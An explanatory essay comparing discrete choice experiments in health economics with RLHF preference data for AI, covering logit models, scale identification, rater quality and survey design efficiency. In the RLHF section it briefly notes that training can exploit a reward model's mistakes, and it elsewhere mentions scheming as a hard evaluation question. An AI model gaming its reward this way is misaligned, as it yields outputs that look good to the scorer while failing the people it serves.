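# Eliciting human value judgments with few answers: what AI preference learning can take from health economics

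## What is being measured, and why are human judgments scarce?

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they value and how much. Health economists use it to estimate how people trade one health outcome against another, such as a shorter wait for treatment against a higher risk of side effects. AI developers use it to train models by paying people to judge which of two outputs is better, then adjusting the model to produce more of what the judges preferred. Careful answers are expensive and people get tired, so both fields want to learn a lot from few answers. The mathematics is nearly the same in both fields, but health economists have spent decades studying how to ask the questions, while AI developers have mostly worked on how to use the answers.

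In one AI preference task, a rater read the question "Do you know who the South African president is?" and replies from two language models. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes this example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models.

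A respondent in a health survey might see two treatments for the same illness. Treatment A starts in two weeks and gives 10 patients in every 100 a lasting side effect. Treatment B starts in twelve weeks and gives it to 2 in every 100. She picks one, then sees another pair with different numbers, and from many such choices the researcher works out how many weeks of waiting people would accept to avoid a given risk. (A survey of this kind is a discrete choice experiment.)

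Both tasks are pairwise comparisons, in which a person judges which of two options is better, but they do not measure quite the same thing. The survey gives the respondent all the relevant facts, so her choice depends only on her values. The rater, by contrast, has to know who the president is. If he picks the wrong answer, a developer who sees only his choice cannot tell whether he is ignorant or has an unusual taste. AI comparisons measure values more cleanly when there is no right answer. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish.

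The survey answer is also a stated preference, because the respondent does not receive the treatment she ticks. In the lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo contrasts this with revealed preference, which researchers infer from real behaviour. People may respond badly to hypothetical questions, but real choices often don't cover the options a researcher cares about. The rater's judgment doesn't quite fit either category, because the two texts in front of him are real but he is judging them on behalf of somebody else, for pay, under written instructions.

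### From comparisons to a trained model

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text, and then learns to imitate good answers that people wrote. Such demonstrations are costly, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to write down. Comparing two answers is much easier than composing an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons next and train a reward model on them. In the usual recipe, as Liu and colleagues describe it, they take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer, and attach an output that produces one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Training then adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over all the pairs:

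log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. If the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, the procedure is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, a method familiar to health economists. But a treatment in a survey has only a handful of attributes, while a mid-sized model such as LLaMA 7B represents a text with 4,096 numerical features that have no agreed meanings.

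The reward model now stands in for the rater. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The penalty is there because a reward model is imperfect. Without it, training tends to find answers that score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It lets a limited stock of comparisons steer a model's behaviour on prompts that no rater ever saw, and it spreads the errors in those comparisons just as widely.

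Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The best possible π under the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Solving for r(x, y) gives τ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. The developer can therefore put this expression into the comparison formula above and train the language model directly on the pairs. Although DPO simplifies the pipeline and needs far less computing power, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes, it still needs the comparisons.

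### One formula in two fields

Where does the logistic curve come from? Economists derive it from the random utility model. Suppose a person attaches a value V to each option, and that each time she chooses, a random error gets added: U_A = V_A + e_A and U_B = V_B + e_B. She picks whichever total is higher. If the errors are independent and follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the difference between them follows a logistic curve, and the chance that she picks A is

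P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−s(V_A − V_B)))

The scale parameter s is larger when the errors are smaller, so it describes how consistently she chooses. With s set to 1 and V written as r, this is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, the formula used in the reward model. Koyejo explains that reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to what choice modellers call utility. The idea behind these models goes back to L. L. Thurstone's studies of food preferences in the 1920s. The economist Daniel McFadden later used such models to forecast demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it opened, and received a Nobel prize in 2000 for the theory.

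Choices cannot reveal everything in this formula. Adding 10 to the value of every option leaves every predicted choice the same, so only differences in value matter. The scale parameter s poses a harder problem. Suppose one respondent values A 2 units above B but answers erratically, with s = 0.5, and another values A only 0.5 units above B but answers very consistently, with s = 2. In both cases s(V_A − V_B) is 1, so both people pick A about 73% of the time, and repeating the question would not tell them apart. Choice data identify only the product of scale and value difference, and separating the two requires another kind of information.

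Reward modellers usually deal with this by fixing s at 1. This is harmless within one dataset if s is constant, because doubling every reward has the same effect on RLHF as halving τ, which the developer tunes anyway. It causes problems when s varies within the dataset. If raters answer carefully on arithmetic and hastily on ethics, a reward model will show small differences between ethical and unethical answers. Training will then favour ethical answers less strongly than correct arithmetic, although the raters may care more about ethics. Koyejo warns that values need normalising before anyone compares them across datasets.

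A single comparison gives ordinal data, showing only which option is better. Cardinal data also record by how much, as when a patient says she would wait ten more weeks to avoid a certain side effect. Some AI developers ask roughly how much better one option is. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, for example, used an eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though people may differ in what they mean by "much". Lambert says almost everyone reduces these answers to chosen and rejected before training. RLHF still treats the resulting scores as cardinal by averaging them over prompts and weighing them against the KL penalty.

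### What a judgment costs

Laboratories publish little about what they pay for preference data, and none of the figures below is a price per judgment. Lambert calls collecting and processing this data the most opaque part of the modern training pipeline, and puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while buyer and vendor work out what they want. Some OpenAI projects had more than ten thousand workers, according to internal documents that Cox (2026) obtained from the company's contractors for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. As an indication of the industry's size, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data to Google, OpenAI and Meta itself, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025).

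Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters, whom they paid $15 for a session of roughly an hour. The tasks included spotting deceptive behaviour, checking facts and predicting which reply a person would prefer. The judgments covered only 3,957 questions, because each question went to three raters in each of three conditions, one unaided and two with AI help.

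If each judgment takes one minute, 35,613 of them cost about $8,900 at $15 an hour. If a specialist paid $100 an hour spends twenty minutes on each, the same number costs nearly $1.2 million. The value judgments that matter most for AI, such as whether a chatbot should help someone confront her brother or how blunt it should be about a prognosis, look more like the second case.

It is unclear how much the extra thinking helps. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open problem whether more time to reflect helps alignment enough to make up for the training data lost. Shi and colleagues found that much longer completion times did not consistently go with higher accuracy. But their questions had answer keys, and reflection may help more with questions of value than with questions of fact.

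A researcher needs about 385 answers to a single question to estimate, within five percentage points, how often people prefer A to B. This assumes that opinion is close to evenly split and that she wants the usual 95% confidence. If she wants a separate estimate for each of ten groups, she needs 3,850 answers. Collecting that many for every pair of chatbot responses would be too expensive, so both fields fit models that use answers about one pair to help estimate preferences for others. But a model fitted to everyone averages over the groups, and on contested questions the researcher may most want to know how the groups differ.

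Even fewer people can answer specialist questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant a certain experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Breaking a large question into smaller ones can help, but some of the smaller ones remain hard and experts disagree about them, so one expert's answer is not enough.

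### Paying for checks

Much of the money goes on checking whether the answers are any good. The contractors who spoke to Cox in September 2026 said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating work. "In a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught," said one. Other contractors review the work. They are told not to use AI detection software because it is unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspicious speed. They must not tell the person under review which signs they found. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

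A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately choosing the worst output. In the formula above, a person who clicks at random has a scale parameter of zero. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer A to B, but a fifth of all answers come from random clickers. The share for A then falls to 82%, and the estimated gap in value between A and B falls from 2.20 to 1.52, a drop of almost a third. Collecting more answers from the same pool would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

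Copying from a chatbot does a different kind of damage, because human answers are most useful where they differ from the chatbot's. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, Shi and colleagues found that three-person committees were right 36.7% of the time unaided, and 20.6% of the time when Sonnet had suggested three candidate answers. The records do not establish that raters were assigned to the two conditions at random, so differences between the raters may explain part of the drop. The drop is still large, and these raters were using AI with permission, through an interface meant to limit deference.

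Checks can introduce errors too. On one of the same study's datasets, the program that read the raters' answers rejected harmless variations in format. It discarded, without warning, 25.8% of the unaided answers and 0.08% of those in one of the assisted conditions. This difference made that kind of assistance look better than it was until the researchers noticed.

### Where people still set the standard

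Developers have good reason to use fewer human judgments, and for many tasks they now do. In mathematics, no rater is needed to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. Lambert describes a similar method for training models to follow instructions. A model is asked to describe the ocean twice, once in lowercase letters and once without that restriction. A few lines of code then check which answer complies, and that answer is preferred. In such narrow domains, these automatic pairs can train a model better than pairs that someone judged for quality. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* points out that rewards based on rules are hard to extend from reasoning problems to diverse human values.

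AI judges can supply some of the judgments that people don't. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, sees promise in having people write a rubric once and letting a model apply it many times. Slashdot relayed a WIRED investigation in which internal documents suggested that the firm GlobalLogic was using human ratings to build an automatic rater, which may eventually replace the Google contractors who provide those ratings. People still have to write the rubric or supply the ratings, and they have to check that the AI judge agrees with people. Singh thinks this checking needs more research.

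Human raters are not especially accurate. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and Sonnet answered 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a method that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78%. None of the methods the researchers tried came close to that. Accuracy is also the wrong test for some questions. One of the study's eight datasets asked which of two replies a person in a conversation had preferred, and the answer key was that person's own choice. A model may get very good at predicting such choices, but its predictions are not a basis for correcting them.

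OpenAI's contractors are in roughly that position when they judge the manner of a reply. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of them read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

In the 2026 preprint *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, some of them at the AI Security Institute, argue that human judgments enter at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want, from choosing training data to supervising finished systems, yet the psychology of these judgments has had strikingly little study. They see the central challenge as amplifying human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI systems produce more behaviour to check and outgrow what unaided experts can follow.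 They name five bottlenecks: people's judgments are biased and shift with the context; their values differ, and they argue about them; they have limited attention and can judge only so many cases; their capacity for counterfactual reasoning (working out how things would go if circumstances were different) is limited; and they can verify only what their own expertise covers. On bias, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions people whose preference between two options shifts when an irrelevant third appears, and people who stop looking once an answer seems good enough.

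Health economists have faced most of these problems. Their respondents are biased, tire easily, disagree about what matters, and often have to imagine an illness they have never had, which takes difficult counterfactual reasoning. The exception is verification, because a health survey tells respondents what each treatment does. Better wording will not help a rater who cannot tell whether a program works.

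## How does a discrete choice experiment turn choices into values?

In a discrete choice experiment (DCE), such as the survey about waiting times and side effects, all the options have the same attributes at different levels. For instance, waiting time is an attribute, and four weeks is one of its levels.

In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed the idea behind this, that people want goods for their characteristics. On this view, a commuter wants a quick and cheap journey, and a train is one way of getting it. McFadden supplied the statistics. According to Econlib, a graduate student at Berkeley asked him in 1965 to help analyse where California's highway department had put its freeways. McFadden set out a general method for such problems in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

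The highway department's choices were real. Market researchers, meanwhile, were asking people to rank or rate invented products, a practice called conjoint analysis. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth instead asked people to choose between invented options, using the statistical theory of experiments to decide which options to show together, so that they could analyse the answers with McFadden's model. According to Louviere and Lancsar's *Choice experiments in health* (2009), which is partly Louviere's account of his own work, the method grew out of practical problems in Australia that conjoint analysis could not solve.

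Carol Propper brought the discrete choice experiment into health economics in 1990, and Mandy Ryan and colleagues promoted it later in the decade. Health economists mostly measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by how healthy the person is. Ryan and others wanted to include things this measure leaves out, such as how long patients wait and how staff deliver their care. The method has since spread widely. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,279 papers from 2018 to 2023.

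### Building the survey

Suppose a hospital wants to know how patients weigh a better chance of successful treatment against a longer wait. The researcher first finds out what else matters to patients, usually through interviews or focus groups. Louviere and Lancsar advise testing and revising the wording until all respondents understand the attributes the same way. This work is slow, and *Over 30 Years of Discrete Choice Experiment Studies in Health Economics*, an early report on 1,560 papers, found that fewer studies used methods like interviews and focus groups to choose attributes than in previous reviews. That is worrying because analysis can't recover the importance of something the survey left out.

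The next step is to choose the levels, which should cover the range the hospital cares about, since answers about waits of two to twelve weeks are little help in valuing a wait of a year. Some combinations of levels make no sense, such as Louviere and Lancsar's example of an illness that begins at age 80 and a treatment that adds 50 years of life. Yet they doubt that researchers should always delete these combinations, because doing so can make it harder to separate the effects of the attributes.

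The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of attributes and levels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference for community health services in people with chronic diseases*, surveyed people aged 60 and over in Sichuan, China. They described each service by six attributes, four with two levels and two with three, which makes 144 possible services and 10,296 possible pairs. They used software to pick 16 choice sets (the groups of options that respondents choose from) and divided these among three versions of the questionnaire.

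The researcher also has to decide whether respondents may refuse every option. Wang and colleagues let people tick "neither". An opt-out is important if the hospital wants to forecast how many patients will come, because real patients can stay at home. Louviere and Lancsar warn that forced choices may not carry over to real life. But a person who ticks "neither" doesn't show which of the two treatments she prefers, so the researcher loses some information about trade-offs.

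Researchers run a pilot before the main survey. The supplement to *A Reporting Checklist for Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Ride, Goranitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of HIV drugs in which people thought aloud on a recorded video call as they answered, so that the researchers could hear what participants had misunderstood. Pilot answers also give rough estimates of people's preferences, which help researchers choose better questions for the main survey. Most researchers now run that survey online, though Wang and colleagues interviewed their older respondents face to face.

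Afterwards the researcher checks the answers. Wang and colleagues repeated one choice set in each version to test consistency, and they excluded 61 of 456 people for failing what they call a rationality test. Of those excluded, 44% lived alone, compared with 20% of those kept, so the check also changed whose preferences they measured. Some inconsistency is normal. A person who picks one option 55% of the time, as the random utility model predicts, will give two different answers to a repeated question almost half the time. Another study in the supplement was more lenient and kept 19 people who had made the same choice in all eight sets, because such answers could reflect real preferences.

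### From choices to weights

Suppose the survey shows that value rises by 0.04 for each percentage point of treatment success and falls by 0.10 for each week of waiting. Treatment A succeeds in 80% of cases and starts after 10 weeks. Treatment B succeeds in 70% and starts after 4. Then

V_A = 0.04 × 80 − 0.10 × 10 = 2.2

V_B = 0.04 × 70 − 0.10 × 4 = 2.4

The difference, V_A − V_B, is −0.2. With the scale parameter set to 1, the logistic formula gives

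P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(0.2)) ≈ 0.45

so about 45% of choices go to A. Economists call this model the conditional logit. With more than two options, the chance of choosing any one of them is exp(V) for that option divided by the sum of exp(V) over all of them.

The weights come from the choices. Suppose 1,000 patients choose between two treatments that both start after eight weeks, one with a 75% chance of success and the other with 70%, and 550 of them pick the first. A share of 55% corresponds to a difference in value of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The treatments differ only by five points of success, so each point is worth 0.04. The same patients then choose between A and B, and 450 pick A, which puts A's value 0.2 below B's. A's ten extra points of success add 0.4, so its six extra weeks must subtract 0.6, or 0.10 a week.

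If the researcher had asked only about A and B, she could not have found either weight. The same 45% would result if patients cared nothing about success and each week lowered an option's value by 0.033. *Issues in the Design of Discrete Choice Experiments*, a summary of a 2018 symposium, warns that some values cannot be estimated at all if a survey uses the wrong combinations. Real surveys ask many more questions, and the answers never agree perfectly because of chance. Software therefore looks for the weights that make the whole set of observed choices most probable.

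Dividing 0.10 by 0.04 gives 2.5, so patients would accept one more week of waiting in return for 2.5 more percentage points of success. Economists call this ratio a marginal rate of substitution. When the attribute being given up is money, the ratio is willingness to pay. In the Sichuan survey, high rather than low access to medicines had a weight of 2.761, and each extra yuan of monthly cost had a weight of −0.037. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of these weights to estimate willingness to pay for better access at 74 yuan a month.

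These ratios don't depend on the unknown scale parameter, which multiplies every weight equally, as Bierlaire shows in *Derivation of the logit model*. Suppose a second group of patients has the same values but answers in a hurry, with half the scale. The researcher would estimate weights of 0.02 and −0.05, and A's share would be 47.5%. The ratio of 0.05 to 0.02 is still 2.5, because the scale cancels, but comparing the two groups' weights directly could wrongly suggest that the hurried patients care half as much about waiting.

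### Predicting an option nobody saw

Once the researcher has the weights, she can value treatments that were never in the survey. A new treatment C that succeeds in 85% of cases after six weeks would have a value of 2.8, and about 60% of patients should choose it over B. McFadden used the same method to forecast demand for the Bay Area's railway, but he estimated his weights from people's real travel. In Access Magazine, he describes looking for an "acid test" of whether the method could forecast demand for an entirely new kind of transport. The official forecast was that 15% of travellers would use the railway. His model predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%.

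The calculation for C assumes, among other things, that values add up, so ten points of success are worth 0.4 whether the patient waits two weeks or forty. But someone whose illness is getting worse may care less about a treatment that starts after forty weeks. A researcher can allow for this by adding a term for the combination of success and waiting, called an interaction, but only if her questions let her estimate it. Many early health DCEs used small designs that cannot separate interactions from the effects of single attributes. Louviere and Lancsar think it unlikely that all the interactions are negligible, and if they aren't, the estimated weights are biased.

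Readers can judge this only if a paper reports which effects its questions could identify. That is one of the 26 items in DIRECT, a reporting checklist that Ride and colleagues published in 2024. The items, which 45 experts helped to choose, range from how the researchers chose the attributes to how precise their results are. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the checklist to 27 studies of what patients, clinicians and the public want from medical AI. On average, the studies reported 84% of the items, but only 10 reported which effects their design could identify. Ride and colleagues had advised against using the checklist as a score, partly because the items may not be equally important.

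The model also assumes that people pay attention to every attribute. If a respondent skips the row about waiting because the table is long, her answers look like those of someone who doesn't mind waiting.

The conditional logit formula also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose the hospital offers treatment B at a second clinic across the road, with the same success rate and the same wait. Most patients would regard this as the same option twice, so A should keep its 45% and the two clinics offering B should share the rest. The formula counts the copy as a separate option, keeps the odds between A and the original B at 45 to 55, and cuts A's predicted share to 29%. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) calls the property "quite unrealistic in many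 choice situations". It proposes a model that allows the random errors of similar options to be correlated but takes more computing.

Predictions from health DCEs have a mixed record. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that compared predictions with people's actual choices about services such as vaccination and screening. The models correctly predicted the choices of 89% of people who took up the service, but only 52% of those who didn't. One plausible reason is that accepting a treatment on a form doesn't commit anyone to having it. The results also varied widely between studies. None of the 14 studies in the wider review tested whether the trade-offs hold in real life, so there is much less evidence for a figure like 2.5 points per week than for a forecast that people will take up a service.

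### When people want different things

So far every patient has had the same weights. The mixed logit model lets each weight vary from person to person, usually along a bell curve, and the researcher estimates the curve's mean and spread. Suppose the weight on a week of waiting averages −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while everyone has a weight of 0.04 on a point of success. About two thirds of patients would then value a week at between 1.25 and 3.75 points of success. About 2% would have a positive weight, meaning they like waiting. A few people may really want a delay, but the 2% could also come from the researcher's choice of curve, because a bell curve always puts some people above zero. Wang and colleagues let the other weights vary but held the weight on cost fixed. Researchers often do this when they want willingness to pay, which they calculate by dividing by the cost weight,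 because a cost weight close to zero gives absurd prices.

A latent class model assumes instead that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own weights. The researcher doesn't know in advance who belongs to which group, so she estimates each group's size and weights, and the probability that a given person belongs to it. Suppose 60% of patients give a week of waiting a weight of −0.04, the other 40% give it −0.19, and both groups give a point of success 0.04. The average weight on waiting is still −0.10, and patients choosing between A and B still choose A about 45% of the time. But the larger group chooses A 54% of the time, and the smaller group only 32%. A hospital that looked only at the total would offer B to everyone, although most of its patients slightly prefer A.

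The researcher can detect such groups only because each person answers several questions. With one answer from each of 1,000 people, the researcher could not tell whether they disagree with one another or are each unsure. Even with repeated answers, researchers can easily mistake noise for a difference in values. Louviere and Lancsar complain that many researchers attribute all unexplained variation to differences in taste, when some people are less consistent than others. This mistake can bias estimates of willingness to pay, even though the scale cancels within any one person's answers. They cite work in which models that allowed consistency to vary predicted the choices of new samples better than mixed logit did, even where mixed logit had fitted the original data better. In the review of medical AI studies, mixed logit and latent class models were common, but few researchers had examined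 differences in consistency.

### Care at home or in a facility

Geng, McGarry and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences for Postacute Care at Home vs Facilities*, asked Americans aged 45 and over to imagine a hospital stay for a stroke or a hip replacement, and to choose where the patient should recover. One option was always a nursing facility, and the other was always care at home with visits from an agency. The options differed in six attributes:

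- travel time for the family
- type of room
- quality rating
- hours of care a relative must give each day
- length of recovery
- cost to the patient

Each of the 1,555 respondents answered 8 questions from a pool of 48. About half answered as the patient and the rest as the main caregiver of a 70-year-old relative. The questions had no opt-out because the researchers wanted to mimic the decision people face when they leave hospital.

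Using a mixed logit model, Geng and colleagues found that people would pay $51.81 more a day for care at home than for a shared room in a facility. Caregivers valued being at home at $45.54 a day and an hour of their own time at $5.66. Dividing the first by the second gives about eight hours, and Geng and colleagues report that caregivers prefer the facility once home care takes more than eight hours a day. Patients valued home at $58.08 a day and an hour of time from the relative caring for them at only $1.53. At those values, patients would still prefer home if care took 24 hours a day of the relative's time, although the survey covered no more than nine.

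Both hourly figures are below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, so they are a poor guide to what hiring somebody to provide the care would cost. They are more useful for showing that the two groups disagree. The researchers could detect this disagreement because they varied the hours of care separately from the price and the quality rating. In real hospital records, families who choose home care may also have more free time or live further from a good facility, and it would be hard to tell which of these explained their choice.

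### Who decides how the options differ

Ordinary RLHF data are closer to the hospital records. Nobody has decided how the two answers shown to a rater should differ, so they may differ in length, accuracy and tone at once. Suppose the longer answer is also the more detailed one in every pair, and raters usually prefer it. They may like detail and put up with length, or they may just like long answers. Like the researcher who asked only about A and B, the developer cannot tell which, and more pairs of the same kind will not help.

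In practice, some long answers are vague and some short ones are detailed, so a large enough dataset can partly separate the effects of length and detail. But the developer has to collect many comparisons to get a few informative ones, whereas a health economist can write a question in which only the waiting time changes. To do the same with chatbot answers, a developer would first have to decide what the attributes of a text are, and then produce two answers that differ in only one of them.

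## Which questions yield the most information per answer?

A researcher who chooses how two treatments differ must also choose the size of the difference. For example, she could ask patients to choose between waits of four and six weeks, or between waits of four and forty weeks. Many answers will be due to chance if the difference is small, and nearly everyone will answer the same way if it is large.

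Statisticians measure what an answer is worth by its Fisher information. For choices between two options that follow the logistic formula, with the scale parameter set to 1, it is

I = Σ p(1 − p) x x′

Here x lists the differences between the two options' attributes, p is the chance that a respondent picks the first option, and the sum runs over all the answers. With only one attribute, x x′ is the difference squared. The variance of the estimated weight is roughly 1/I, so one answer to a question reduces the variance about as much as two answers to a question with half the information.

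Large differences increase x, but they also push p towards 1, which shrinks p(1 − p) towards zero. The table shows the net effect for an attribute with a weight of 1. Its last column assumes that 5% of all answers are random clicks.

| Difference | Share choosing the better option | Information per answer | Answers needed for equal precision | Drop in the estimated weight from random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
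| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 223 | 6% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 100 | 10% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 155 | 22% |

No other difference is more informative than 2.4, so the best question is one that about 92% of people answer the same way. This is surprising because an even split looks more informative. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommend measuring where uncertainty is highest, and they show that an exam question reveals most about a student's ability when she has a 50% chance of answering correctly. In that model the unknown ability is added to a known difficulty, so the information is p(1 − p), which peaks at one half. In a choice experiment the unknown weight multiplies the difference. Two options that differ in only one attribute split people evenly only if the difference is zero or nobody cares about the attribute, and a choice between identical options reveals nothing.

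The 92% rule depends heavily on the logistic curve being right. Hardly anyone prefers a longer wait, so when two treatments differ only in waiting time, the 8% who choose the slower one are mostly making mistakes. The estimate therefore depends on how often people make mistakes, and a few careless answers change that share a lot. A cautious researcher might accept a difference somewhat smaller than 2.4 to reduce this problem.

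### Two attributes at once

With two attributes, the information is a two-by-two matrix. Its diagonal entries show how much the answers reveal about each weight, and the off-diagonal entry shows how far the two attributes varied together. The D-criterion reduces the matrix to its determinant, which is the product of the diagonal entries minus the square of the off-diagonal entry. The larger the determinant, the smaller the range of plausible values for both weights together. A survey that asks only about treatments A and B has a determinant of zero, so it cannot separate the two weights. Researchers can also use the D-criterion to choose pairs of chatbot answers for people to compare.

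When two attributes have weights close to zero, p is about one half for every question. The researcher could vary one attribute at a time, with differences of (1, 0) in one question and (0, 1) in the other. This gives 0.25 units of information about each weight, and the determinant of the information matrix is 0.0625. If she varies both attributes in both questions, with differences of (1, 1) and (1, −1), each question gives 0.25 units about each weight, for a total of 0.5, and the off-diagonal entries cancel. The determinant is then 0.25, four times as large. With two weights, the determinant grows with the square of the number of answers, so varying both attributes gives as much information as asking twice as many one-attribute questions.

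The advantage shrinks when patients care more about the attributes. If both weights are 1, then 88% of patients give the same answer to the (1, 1) question, and the determinant is only 2.7 times as large. The first option in that question is better on both attributes, so the answers give no information about the rate at which patients would trade one for the other. That information all comes from the (1, −1) question, on which these patients split evenly. So an evenly balanced question is best for finding the trade-off rate, even though a lopsided one is best for finding the size of a weight.

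A hospital that wants to know how many points of success a week is worth should therefore not judge its questions by the D-criterion alone. *Issues in the Design of Discrete Choice Experiments* describes C-efficiency, which ranks designs by how precisely they estimate a ratio such as willingness to pay. The paper recommends choosing the measure that matches what the decision-maker will use.

### What respondents can manage

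Questions that vary every attribute at once are hard to answer. A question with a difference of (1, 0) has an obvious answer, but (1, −1) requires the respondent to weigh a gain against a loss, and a survey with eight attributes may require her to weigh eight differences together. People who find this too difficult answer less consistently or use shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute. The questions that are most efficient in theory may therefore produce worse data than easier ones.

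A partial profile design makes questions easier by keeping some attributes the same in both options and changing which ones from question to question. The protocol for *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* lists 14 attributes that matter to patients but puts only four of them in each question. To cover 15 attributes, *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* instead grouped related symptoms and "folded in" some of the groups, so that a respondent read one level for the whole group rather than one for each symptom.

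*Simulated Annealing for Model‐Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (Mao and Kessels, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which partial profiles cut dropout by 30% and made choices 33% more consistent. If the gain in consistency means that the scale parameter rose by a third, the precision of small weights, relative to their size, would rise by a factor of about 1.77, because it grows with the square of the scale. That would make up for most of the factor of two that a researcher loses by varying one attribute at a time.

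Partial profiles work less well when attributes interact. Mao and Kessels give the example of a migraine, whose severity a person cannot judge without knowing how long it lasts. If a question leaves out the duration, respondents have to imagine one, and they may imagine different ones. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* dealt with this by printing the constant attributes above each question, such as a 0% risk for every treatment.

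The researcher also has to plan for interactions before knowing which ones exist. Mao and Kessels describe a survey about which patients the public would treat first. Its designers allowed for interactions between the type of treatment and five other attributes, but only those with disease severity and the patient's age turned out to matter. The designers had therefore chosen their questions for a model they did not end up using. Mao and Kessels suggest choosing questions that do reasonably well under both a simple model and one with interactions.

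### Guessing the answers in advance

All these calculations require p, which depends on the weights the survey is supposed to find. An orthogonal design avoids this problem by varying each attribute independently of the others across the survey, so that their effects can be separated whatever people prefer. But it ignores how people are likely to answer, so it can waste questions on pairs where one option is better in every way.

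To build a D-efficient design, software starts from a guess at the weights, called a prior, and searches for the set of questions with the largest determinant. It usually begins with random questions, changes one level at a time, and keeps each change that increases the determinant. This search can get stuck on a set that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. Mao and Kessels's program sometimes accepts a worse set temporarily to get past such points. Across 144 simulated surveys with partial profiles, designs from an older program were on average 92.6% as efficient as theirs, so their designs needed about seven fewer answers per hundred for the same precision.

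A bad prior can lose much more information than that, and underestimating how much people care is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose the researcher expects a weight of 1 and uses a difference of 2.4. If the true weight is 0.5, she gets 58% of the information she would have got from the best question. If it is 2, she gets 42%, because 99% of people choose the same option. If it is 3, she gets 9%.

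A Bayesian D-efficient design replaces the single guess with a range of possible weights and maximises the average logarithm of the determinant over that range. If the researcher thinks that 0.5, 1 and 2 are equally likely, her best single difference is about 2.0. Using 2.0 instead of 2.4 raises her share of the attainable information from 42% to 64% if the weight is 2, but lowers it from 100% to 96% if the weight is 1 and from 58% to 45% if it is 0.5.

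Few of the recent studies use Bayesian D-efficient designs. Zhang and colleagues reviewed experiments on medical AI and identified the design method for 25 of them. Only one used a Bayesian design. Thirteen used D-efficient or D-optimal designs, seven used orthogonal designs or similar fractions of all possible combinations, and four used other approaches.

The choice of design may matter less than the arithmetic implies. At the symposium that led to *Issues in the Design of Discrete Choice Experiments*, Deborah Street compared three ways of constructing designs under two different assumptions about preferences, and most of the designs did well on both bias and accuracy. With a large sample, almost any design that allows the effects to be estimated separately will be precise enough. Good priors matter most when respondents are few or expensive, or when the researcher wants to know about individuals.

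A researcher with no pilot results can take her prior from the survey's first respondents, but she cannot know in advance how many she needs. A larger first group gives better estimates but leaves fewer respondents to answer the improved questions.

### Using earlier answers to choose the next question

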